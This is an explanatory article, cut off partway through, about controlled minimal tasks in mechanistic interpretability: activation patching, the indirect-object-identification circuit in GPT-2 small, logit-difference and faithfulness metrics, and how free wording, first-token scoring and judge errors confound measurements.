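# Controlled minimal tasks in mechanistic interpretability and the objection that they are unrealistic

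## What is a controlled minimal task?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to find out how a neural network arrives at its output, including which internal parts are involved and what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering. Researchers divide the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

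A controlled minimal task is a set of prompts that differ from one another in one respect and ask a question with one short right answer, so that a computer can score the output. Researchers often use such tasks because most of the networks they study are language models, which are hard to analyse because they do so much at once. A model that writes a paragraph about a shop keeps track of grammar, topic, tone and the people involved, all in the same computation, and it could have written the paragraph in many other acceptable ways. If each prompt asks for one item, usually a single word, rather than a list or a passage, the task is also called a single-item task.

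The best-known example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model is given an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and should predict "Mary" as the next word. Researchers can now describe in some detail how one small language model does this. Critics question how much this reveals about what language models do outside such tasks.

### The parts of a language model

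A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a teaching tool for non-experts, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". In GPT-2, the names "Mary" and "John" are one token each. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Each run produces one new token, so for a longer answer the model appends that token to the text and runs again.

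*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual picture of what lies between a model's input and output. At each token position, the model holds a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the vector for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. The residual stream does no computing itself, and Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel between all the layers. Because it is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution without editing the others.

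Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight, called its "attention", and copies a transformed version of the information there to the current position. The heads in a layer work independently of one another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, simple units that each combine the incoming numbers into one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

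Components are the parts of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, usually attention heads, MLP layers and neurons. These may not be the natural units, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Nobody has settled what the right units are.

### Patching and ablation on one pair of prompts

Activations, the numbers that each component produces during a run, can show that a head is active when the model outputs "Mary", but finding out whether the head affects that output requires intervening on it. The standard method is activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the model using two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above, in which John gives the apple and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt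 is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of its components.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one head with the saved activation from the clean run. See how far the output moves from "John" back towards "Mary".

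The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head. Because the two prompts have the same length, grammar and topic, a head that only detects that the text is English, or that a person's name should come next, produces much the same activation in both. Swapping that activation has almost no effect. The heads that do have an effect carry the difference between John giving and Mary giving.

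The effect is usually measured by the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 after patching some head. The patch has recovered 3 of the 8 points between the two runs, or about 38 per cent. A recovered fraction of 0 means that patching had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure over plain probability, partly because measuring probability can miss components that push the model away from the right answer.

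The second prompt determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any component that represents that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. In IOI, the second prompt can be changed in several ways. If only the giver changes, as in the IOI pair above, both the name and the position of the indirect object change. If the first two names also swap places, only the name changes. If a third person does the giving ("Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave"), no name is repeated, so patching finds the components that depend on the repetition.

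The direction of patching also matters. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run, as in the three steps above, shows which components are sufficient to restore the answer. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a component that works only if it gets input from both A and B. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the result, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If input from either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the result, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it.

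Some earlier studies made their corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with simply swapping names on IOI, and the two methods picked out different heads. With noise, one head in the first layer appeared to hurt performance, although other evidence shows that it helps. They suggest this happens because noise, unlike an ordinary sentence with another name in it, puts the model into states that never occur with real text, and they call their evidence for this tentative.

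Ablation is a coarser method that removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest form sets the activation to zero, but this value is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Many researchers therefore replace the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes what varies among those prompts and keeps what they have in common.

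That last property once misled Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who did the main study of IOI, *Interpretability in the Wild*. As they recount in a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, they first ablated the heads that detect the repeated name by replacing their outputs with an average over IOI prompts. To their surprise, this had little effect. The average no longer contained information about which name was repeated, but it still contained the information that one of them was. The published version averages over sentences with three different names, so that no name is repeated.

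### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which were fixed sentences with slots for two names, a place and an object. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and used only single-token words. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

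A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit that does roughly this. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation graph (its network of components and connections) that is said to carry out a task. To find the circuit, they first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that influence those, and so on. They used path patching, a finer kind of patching that changes a head's effect on one chosen later component and holds the other heads fixed. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

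| Class | Heads | Work in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the record left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
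| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The "S" stands for the subject, John. The evidence for the name movers is particularly good. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and a separate check of their weights shows that they copy nearly any name they attend to. The name was among the top five output tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The role of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

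One of their experiments shows especially well what a rigid template is good for. The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John in two ways, by passing on the name ("avoid John") or by passing on its place in the sentence ("avoid the second name"). In normal text the two go together. Wang and colleagues wrote new sets of prompts in which one signal stayed as it was while they reversed the other or replaced it with a random one, and they patched the S-inhibition heads from these. With the position signal reversed and the name intact, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now leaned towards the wrong person. With a random name and the position intact it fell only to 2.45. The results fit a simple sum quite well:

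logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and a random name counts as 0. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. It is difficult to see how anyone could have separated the two effects using sentences collected from the web.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent because the backup heads compensated. Someone who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The account also leaves out the MLP layers. The model can still do the task without any one of them except the first, but it fails when all the later ones are removed, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate why.

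The paper gives two reasons for choosing IOI. The task is linguistically meaningful, and an algorithm that people can understand solves it. The companion post explains the choice more candidly, describing IOI as "a crisp, algorithmic task" whose discrete steps the researchers expected to produce discrete components in the model. Template sentences also make it easy to produce matched pairs for patching. The post calls the whole approach "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is, and acknowledges that IOI is probably unrepresentative of the behaviours one might want to understand.

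Researchers may now also choose a task because it has already been widely studied. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the cases GPT-2 small gets wrong, uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the template varies along known dimensions, and there is a lot of earlier work to compare with. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call IOI one of the most studied tasks in the field. They also included two tasks that interpretability researchers had rarely studied, because they were concerned that methods might otherwise improve only on a narrow set of prompts.

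### Faithfulness, and what an average hides

A circuit is only a hypothesis until someone tests whether it can produce the behaviour alone. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues compared the logit difference of the full model, 3.56, with that of the circuit. The two differed by 0.46, or 13 per cent of the full model's value, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of the model's performance.

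Mueller and colleagues use a ratio instead, and so do Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit 2. If ablation means inserting activations from the prompt with the opposite answer, the fully ablated model might score −4. Then f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If ablation instead gives the two names equal logits, m(∅) is 0, and a circuit that also scores 2 gets f = 0.5. Such a percentage therefore means little unless the study also states how it ablated the components.

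A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a value of 0 means it does no better than the ablated model. Values can fall outside this range. For instance, a circuit that omits the negative name movers may well outperform the full model. That is good if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but bad if the aim is to describe what the model does. Mueller and colleagues propose a separate score for each aim.

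A circuit with a high score may still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether performance changed equally in both. It did when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a computer search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. Evidently, parts of the model outside the circuit's 26 heads can also perform much of the task.

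The scores are also averages over many prompts. The companion post puts the spread of the logit difference at about 40 per cent, has no good explanation for it, and suggests that the model may use subtly different circuits for different templates. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a LessWrong post, tested all 9 million prompts that fit one ordering of the original templates and names, and found that the model fails for a sizeable share of the names, including "Lisa". The 99.3 per cent comes from a lenient test that compares two names and ignores every other word. The right name got an average probability of 49 per cent. Later studies that report plain accuracy on their own IOI prompts give lower scores for GPT-2 small: 92 per cent in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, and 79.7 per cent in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

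### Toy models, minimal tasks and ordinary text

People use the word "toy" for quite different kinds of research. In the strict sense, a toy model is a small network that researchers train in order to study it. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Sharkey and colleagues cite another well-known example, a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which nobody had anticipated. Training a network on only one task makes it easier to understand completely, but leaves open whether a large language model contains anything similar.

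In the study of indirect object identification (IOI), only the prompts are artificial. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text, with no specific training on IOI, and its name movers and S-inhibition heads developed because they helped predict that text. The objection that a toy model would never have arisen in practice therefore does not apply. GPT-2 small is also harder to study than a toy model, because the same heads serve many other purposes.

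The most demanding kind of study examines a real model on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues did a little of this when they checked how some of the attention heads in their circuit behave on web pages, but they say that the circuit itself describes only one set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda state this limit more generally, saying that patching results cover only the prompts used to produce them. The arguments about realism are mostly about the gap between studying a real model on a minimal task and studying the same model on ordinary text.

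The gap is easy to overlook because a task's name suggests more than the experiment covers. Mueller and colleagues remark that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name in the IOI sentence with a random one, the experiment studies how the model prefers the right name to a random name. Producing the right name in the first place is a different task, though both are called IOI.

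### Minimal pairs in linguistics

The design is older than interpretability. Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one small respect that makes one acceptable and the other not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) applied the idea to LSTMs, an earlier type of neural network. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb must be "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A language model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

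Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict the number of the verb, using about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia. It made mistakes in only 0.83 per cent of cases, but a network that saw only the common nouns in each sentence was wrong in only 4.2 per cent. Most real sentences are so easy that a good score on them is weak evidence that a network has learned grammar. When Linzen and colleagues picked out the sentences in which the last noun before the verb differed from it in number, the full network erred in about 6 per cent of cases and the nouns-only network in 46 per cent. To simplify the analysis of single units inside the network, they wrote their own phrases instead of using Wikipedia, and compared "The toys of the boy" with "The toys that the boy".

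*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied the method on a much larger scale, with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs across English grammar. A model's probability for a sentence can stand in for a judgement of grammar only if nothing else affects it, but sentence length and word choice both do. Warstadt and colleagues therefore generated all their sentences from templates, so that the two sentences in a pair were equal in length and differed in at most one vocabulary item.

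The work described so far concerned what models prefer. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber, Linzen and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to the model's internals, following a method that Jesse Vig and others had used on gender bias a year earlier. The researchers changed the subject of a sentence from "author" to "authors" and measured how the odds of the two verb forms shifted. Then they kept the original sentence but set a single neuron to the value it would have had after the change, a technique also called activation patching. They too generated their prompts from templates, because in real text the model might have often seen a certain noun and verb together.

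A linguist keeps the beginning fixed, as in "The author near the senators", and compares a right continuation with a wrong one. Patching instead requires two correct beginnings that call for different words, such as "The author near the senators" for "is" and "The authors near the senators" for "are". *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) converted a collection of linguistic tests into 29 tasks of this form. The two IOI prompts, with John giving in one and Mary in the other, also have this form.

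Controlled tasks have drawbacks in linguistics too. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their templates occasionally produce implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". They argue that both sentences in the pair are then equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the benchmark for sentences with little structural variety and odd meanings. The researcher Stephen Casper, among others, has made similar complaints about IOI. The same defence is weaker there because it supports only a claim about the difference between two prompts. People who study IOI usually hope to learn something about the model, which will rarely process sentences about apples and stores. How much more certain does the control make us about causes, and how much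 of the model's ordinary behaviour does it leave out?

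## Why do several valid answers and differences of style confound a measurement?

A confound is something that varies along with the factor under study and could explain the result in its place. If a language model can word its answer freely, the wording is a confound, because an intervention may change it and leave the content alone. Take an invented example. A researcher asks a chat model for the capital of France, ablates one attention head, and asks again. The replies have these probabilities:

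| Reply | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| "It is Paris" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A wrong city | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose the researcher's score is the probability that the first token is "Paris", and intervening on a head lowers it by two thirds. The head affects whether the model answers with a word or with a sentence, and 95 per cent of the replies are right both before and after the intervention. But the drop in the score makes the head look like the place where the model stores the fact.

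Checking only the most likely first token is no better, because that token is "The" in both cases and the model scores zero twice. It would also score zero if the ablation had changed "The capital is Paris" to "The capital is Rome".

### One answer in many wordings

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so each acceptable wording leaves less for the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Bathtub" would also be right and is a much more common word, but it isn't an option, so the probability the model gives it isn't counted. "Whirlpool bath" may then score lower than "Puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous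 nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

To correct for this, they divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", so that answers weren't penalised for rare wording. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on one set of school science questions but fell from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on another.

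Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much damage the competition can do. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35. That leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, other wordings cannot change the model's choice if

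1 − (total probability of the listed options) < p(top option) − p(second option)

Listing the options in the prompt and adding two solved examples met this condition at least 95 per cent of the time in models trained to follow instructions. Some models without that training gave the options more probability when the prompt listed them, but became much less accurate. Competition between wordings therefore can't be the only reason such models choose wrongly.

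The condition also ensures only that other wordings don't change which option scores highest. They can still affect how much a score changes, which is what patching experiments usually measure.

The probability of a single text can also be split among different token sequences. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that GPT-2 can build the text "a!=b" from two such sequences. Computing the probability of only one leaves out part of the probability of the text.

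### A first token that does not reveal the answer

Researchers often score only the first token of a reply, since this takes a single run of the model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this shortcut on multiple-choice questions in *My Answer is C*. For six chat models, they compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its full reply. On questions from opinion surveys, the two differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Some replies began with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and others were refusals.

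On exam questions, the smallest model scored 41.0 per cent when graded on its full replies but only 34.9 per cent when graded on its first tokens. A sample answer in the prompt could also bias the first-token results. When the sample answer was "C", the first-token method recorded C about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the full replies were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that full replies also gave more stable results when the researchers altered the questions, except for one model whose first tokens usually matched its replies, where both methods were about equally stable.

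These models are now old, but newer ones also have strong habits about how to begin. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) gave models mathematical problems. Replies to these tend to open with words like "First", "Let" or "To". They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct start with each of its 20 most likely first tokens in turn, then continue normally. The most likely token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth about 0.000013, but the share of correct solutions fell only from 87.69 to 85.41 per cent. Models with up to 72 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

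The chat-trained version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on a single opening token, although other openings led to correct solutions about as often. In the version without chat training, the preference was weaker, and less likely openings led to worse solutions. This comparison can't show which part of the training caused the difference, but it suggests that the first token of a chat model's reply may be a particularly poor guide to the reply's content.

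Indirect object identification (IOI) largely avoids the difficulty. GPT-2 small has had no chat training, and the prompt stops just before the name.

### Interventions that change only the style

The format, tone and length of a model's answers depend on its components, just as the facts in them do. Related results suggest that an ablation could easily change only the style, though direct measurements of how often this happens are hard to find.

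Sometimes a score changes along with the formatting even when nobody has intervened on the model. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes giving ChatGPT the same query several times, asking it to grade a piece of research. Two replies gave the grade 3, but the probability of that grade was 90 per cent in the reply that put it in bold and 82 per cent in the one that didn't. A researcher who had ablated part of the model between the two queries might have mistaken the 8-point difference for an effect of the ablation.

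A reply's length also affects the score if the score is an average over all the reply's tokens. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that tokens become more predictable as a text goes on. After about the twentieth token, the average log probability rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten tokens. An ablation that only made the model wordier could therefore improve its score.

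An intervention may also stop the model from reaching an answer, which is different from making it answer wrongly. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes an experiment on "receiver heads", a kind of attention head that seemed important for reasoning. Ablating 512 of them cut accuracy on mathematical problems from 64 to 28 per cent, while ablating 512 other heads cut it to 37 per cent. But some of the replies produced after ablation never reached an answer. When the researchers excluded these, the figures were 29 and 39 per cent, so ablating receiver heads still reduced accuracy more.

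### Different text after the first difference

Once two replies differ by one token, the model generates every later token from different text. In the invented example, it continues after "Paris" in one reply and after "The" in another. If an attention head is more active at the second position in one of these replies, the difference may be due entirely to the preceding word.

An ablation can change the second token directly, by altering the computation that produces it, or indirectly, by changing the first token. Comparing the finished replies does not separate these two effects.

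Kim and No give an idea of how strong the second route is. They deleted the first token from each reply and measured how much the rest varied in meaning. It varied most when they had drawn the first token with equal probability from the 20 most likely tokens, even though the model sampled all later tokens normally.

Comparing scores only on the words that two texts share doesn't solve the problem, because earlier differences between the texts can still change those scores. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) edited some tokens in a text and scored the result with GPT-2 Large, and the scores of later, unedited tokens changed too. A researcher can instead use the same text in both runs, but then at least one run uses text that the model might not have written.

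### Noise from sampling and from judges

The probabilities in the invented example would be unknown in practice. For whole replies, a researcher has to estimate them by drawing samples. With 100 replies before the ablation and 100 after, and a true success rate of 95 per cent in both, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An ablation that really cost the model 3 points would be lost in this noise. The probability of a single next token needs no sampling, because one run of the model yields it directly. (Commercial services may add some noise of their own. ChatGPT occasionally returned different probabilities for identical replies to the same query.)

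A person or program then has to decide which replies are right. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested several ways of identifying the chosen option in a reply to a survey question. String matching was correct in only 55 per cent of cases. A language model was correct in 35 per cent of cases when given only instructions, and in 72 per cent when also given four examples. It reached 99 per cent, but only after training on 1,000 labelled replies from the same task.

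*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) gives more recent figures from studies of how well models follow many instructions at once. In one study, the judge model wrongly rejected 11.5 per cent of correct answers, an error about as large as the effect under study, which was a decline of just over 11 per cent. In another, a judge model marked 65.7 per cent of replies as following all ten instructions, while a program that checked each instruction passed only 21.3 per cent. Programs make mistakes too. One rejected replies that contained a required phrase because the model had added markup to highlight it.

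A judge's errors largely cancel out in a comparison of replies before and after an ablation if the error rate is constant, but the rate may depend on style. If a judge makes more mistakes on long replies, an ablation that changes the length of replies will also appear to change their correctness. Kutomanov notes that the data from the first of these studies are not enough to tell whether the judge's errors became more frequent as the conversations grew longer.

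### What a forced choice removes

The logit difference avoids most of these problems because it compares only one right token with one wrong token. It requires no samples or judge, and there is no later text to compare.

It can also remove the effect of competing wordings, which follows from the way a model computes probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of token a, its probability is

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Z

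where Z is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. Z is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

ln(p(a) / p(b)) = z(a) − z(b)

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) converts the average logit difference in IOI, about 3.5, into odds of 33 to 1 for the right name.

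Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.60, the wrong one 0.15, and all other tokens together 0.25. An ablation makes the model more likely to begin with one of these other tokens by adding 1.61 to each of their logits, which multiplies their unnormalized probabilities by five. After normalization, the right answer has a probability of 0.30, the wrong one 0.075, and the rest 0.625. The model has lost half of its ability if we measure it by the probability of the right answer. But the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is unchanged, since ln(0.60/0.15) and ln(0.30/0.075) both equal ln 4, or about 1.39.

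Probability also doesn't rise evenly with a token's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to the logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The starting probability depends partly on how much probability goes to other wordings of the answer, so the same component could look trivial with one phrasing of a question and crucial with another.

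The choice of measure has changed results. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small with the names swapped, they found one of the two negative name movers using probability and both using the logit difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the logit difference was still the usual recommendation.

### Where the cancellation fails

The argument works only if the shift in style changes both probabilities by the same factor. The capital-city example violates this condition. Suppose that the wrong replies all consist of the single word "London". The logit difference then falls from ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, before the ablation to ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, after it, although the model is right just as often.

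The ablation must have lowered the logit of "Paris" relative to that of "London", because merely making "The" more likely would have reduced the probabilities of both by the same proportion. The head might, for instance, put an answer the model already has at the start of the reply. Without the head, the model would still give the answer, but a few words later.

A change of language could have the opposite effect. "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, but "London" becomes "Londres". If an ablation made the model more likely to reply in French, the logit of "London" might fall while that of "Paris" stayed the same. The logit difference would then rise even though the model had become no better at recalling capitals.

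A patch that only damages the model can also look successful. In the earlier patching example, the logit difference started at −4 and the target was 4. A patch that broke the model and left both names with equal logits would bring the difference to 0 and seem to recover half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and advise checking the two answers separately.

The logit difference cancels out any change shared by both answers, and sometimes that change matters. If an ablation made both names a thousand times less likely, the logit difference would stay the same, but the model would hardly ever write either name, so it helps to report probabilities as well. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses both measures to distinguish changes in the answer tokens from changes across the whole vocabulary.

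A question with four options also has no single wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted from the right answer's. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right option's logit with the average change over all four, since a patch may put the right option ahead by lowering the other logits.

Even a valid logit difference may not correspond to anything a user would notice. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating a group of heads in OLMoE narrowed the model's margin on IOI but left its top answer essentially unchanged. Whether those heads matter depends on whether one is studying the model's computation or its output.

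A forced choice makes a circuit's answers easy to score, but an average score can conceal where the circuit and the model disagree. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares their individual answers. By average logit difference, the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has a faithfulness of 0.956. When the model chooses the right name, the circuit makes the same choice 99.5 per cent of the time. When the model chooses the wrong name, the circuit agrees only 15.2 per cent of the time and usually chooses the right name instead. The model's errors are so rare that they barely affect the average. In a separate test, restoring some of the omitted heads at particular positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent.

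### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Recent studies handle awkwardly worded answers in different ways. Zhang and colleagues exclude them by using only models in which each answer is a single token, so they tested subtraction on Llama 3.1 8B but not on Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5, which split numbers into digits. This keeps scoring simple, but it limits the study to models whose tokenizers suit the task.

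*Beyond Patching* (November 2026) keeps answers of several tokens but scores only the first token of each, as the original versions of its tasks did. This is harmless for most pairs of country names, but it would fail for South Africa and South Korea if both began with the token "South", because the logit difference would always be zero.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) investigate whether a model relies on different components for the same fact when the form of the question changes. Their facts include capital cities. Their prompts ask for a fixed format and supply the word "Answer:", so the model has little room for an introduction. They count the next token as correct if it differs from the expected token only in capitalization or spacing, or if it is the beginning of the expected token. Otherwise, they let the model write three tokens and look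 for the answer there, so "Hmm, Paris" also counts as correct.

In the invented example, this rule would accept "It is Paris" but miss "The capital is Paris", where the name is probably the fourth token. It would also wrongly accept "Not Paris". Both misjudged replies are unlikely after "Answer:", so using the two safeguards together works better than using either alone.

Elhelo and colleagues also try to avoid ablations that merely break the format. They search for components whose removal makes the model fail on one fact in one kind of question. For multiple-choice questions with four options, they try to lower the probability of the right option to 0.25, which is chance level, and raise the total probability of the wrong options to 0.75. A model that had stopped choosing among the options would miss the second target. Open questions have no list of wrong options, so for those they rely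 on the looser scoring.

All these methods assume that everyone can tell content from style. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended work. To them, consistency meant that the meaning or logic stayed the same, even if the phrasing varied. But they had no agreed unit for measuring variation in text, and most judged it by reading the outputs. They also found it hard to tell whether a change in the outputs came from a new prompt or from chance.

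One researcher had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido, and the researcher wondered whether such stories were similar. When a model is asked for the capital of France, it is obvious which word has to stay the same. But if an ablation renamed the dog in one of these stories, one researcher might call that a change of content and another a change of style.

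## How is a task built so that only one thing varies?

Researchers start from something the model already does well, write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, and discard any pair that also differs in another way, such as the number of tokens. They then choose how to score the answers and check the result on prompts and components that weren't used to find it. Each step removes a confound or a source of error, but most also leave out part of what the model does in ordinary use.

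### A behaviour the model performs reliably

An ablation can't show which components an ability depends on if the model lacks the ability. In their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues therefore want a model to do well on both a task's original prompts and the altered versions that supply activations for patching. GPT-2 small gets only 6 per cent of their simplest multiple-choice questions right. When they compare only the scores of the four answer letters, it gets 30 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They use GPT-2 small only for indirect object identification (IOI).

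A weak preference for the right answer also makes the patching score unstable, because the score divides the effect of a patch by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A random fluctuation of half a point changes the score by 6 percentage points if the gap is 8 points, but by 100 if the gap is half a point. *Beyond Patching* describes an apparent case in Pythia-160M on a task that involves comparing years. Scores that should lie between 0 and 1 went above 1.5 and below −0.5, even when the researchers patched heads in random order. They attribute this to a small gap. The same task gave stable scores in GPT-2 small, a model of about the same size.

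This step removes chance successes. It also removes everything the model has only half learned, and so most of its mistakes.

### Two prompts that differ in one word

The prompts "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire" differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the first needs a singular verb and the second a plural one. Topic, tone and sentence structure are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference in the verb a model predicts.

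*Beyond Patching* requires several rewordings of each prompt, and a program checks every reworded pair against a set of rules. The text before and after the changed words must match exactly. Each rewording must end with the same token as the original, and the important name or number must appear as often as before. The sentence frame may not contain words that hint at the answer. For a task about the citizenship of famous people, for example, *Beyond Patching* banned more than 50 names of countries, nationalities, languages and continents.

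Changing one word can change more than one thing. Another pair in the same collection, "The photographer wished that" and "The man wished that", should show how occupational stereotypes affect the choice between "she" and "he". But the swap also replaces an occupation with a general word for a person, and some components may respond to that. Conversely, turning "These students" into "This student" changes two words but only the grammatical number.

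A single fixed frame leaves out the variety of ordinary wording. Researchers can restore a little of that variety by using several frames. For example, Mueller and colleagues put each pair of numbers in their arithmetic task into six frames, ranging from "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" to a bare equation.

### Equal length and matching positions

Patching copies an activation from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. If one prompt has an extra token near the beginning, the later tokens no longer line up, and the patch mixes the effect of the intended change with the effect of the shift.

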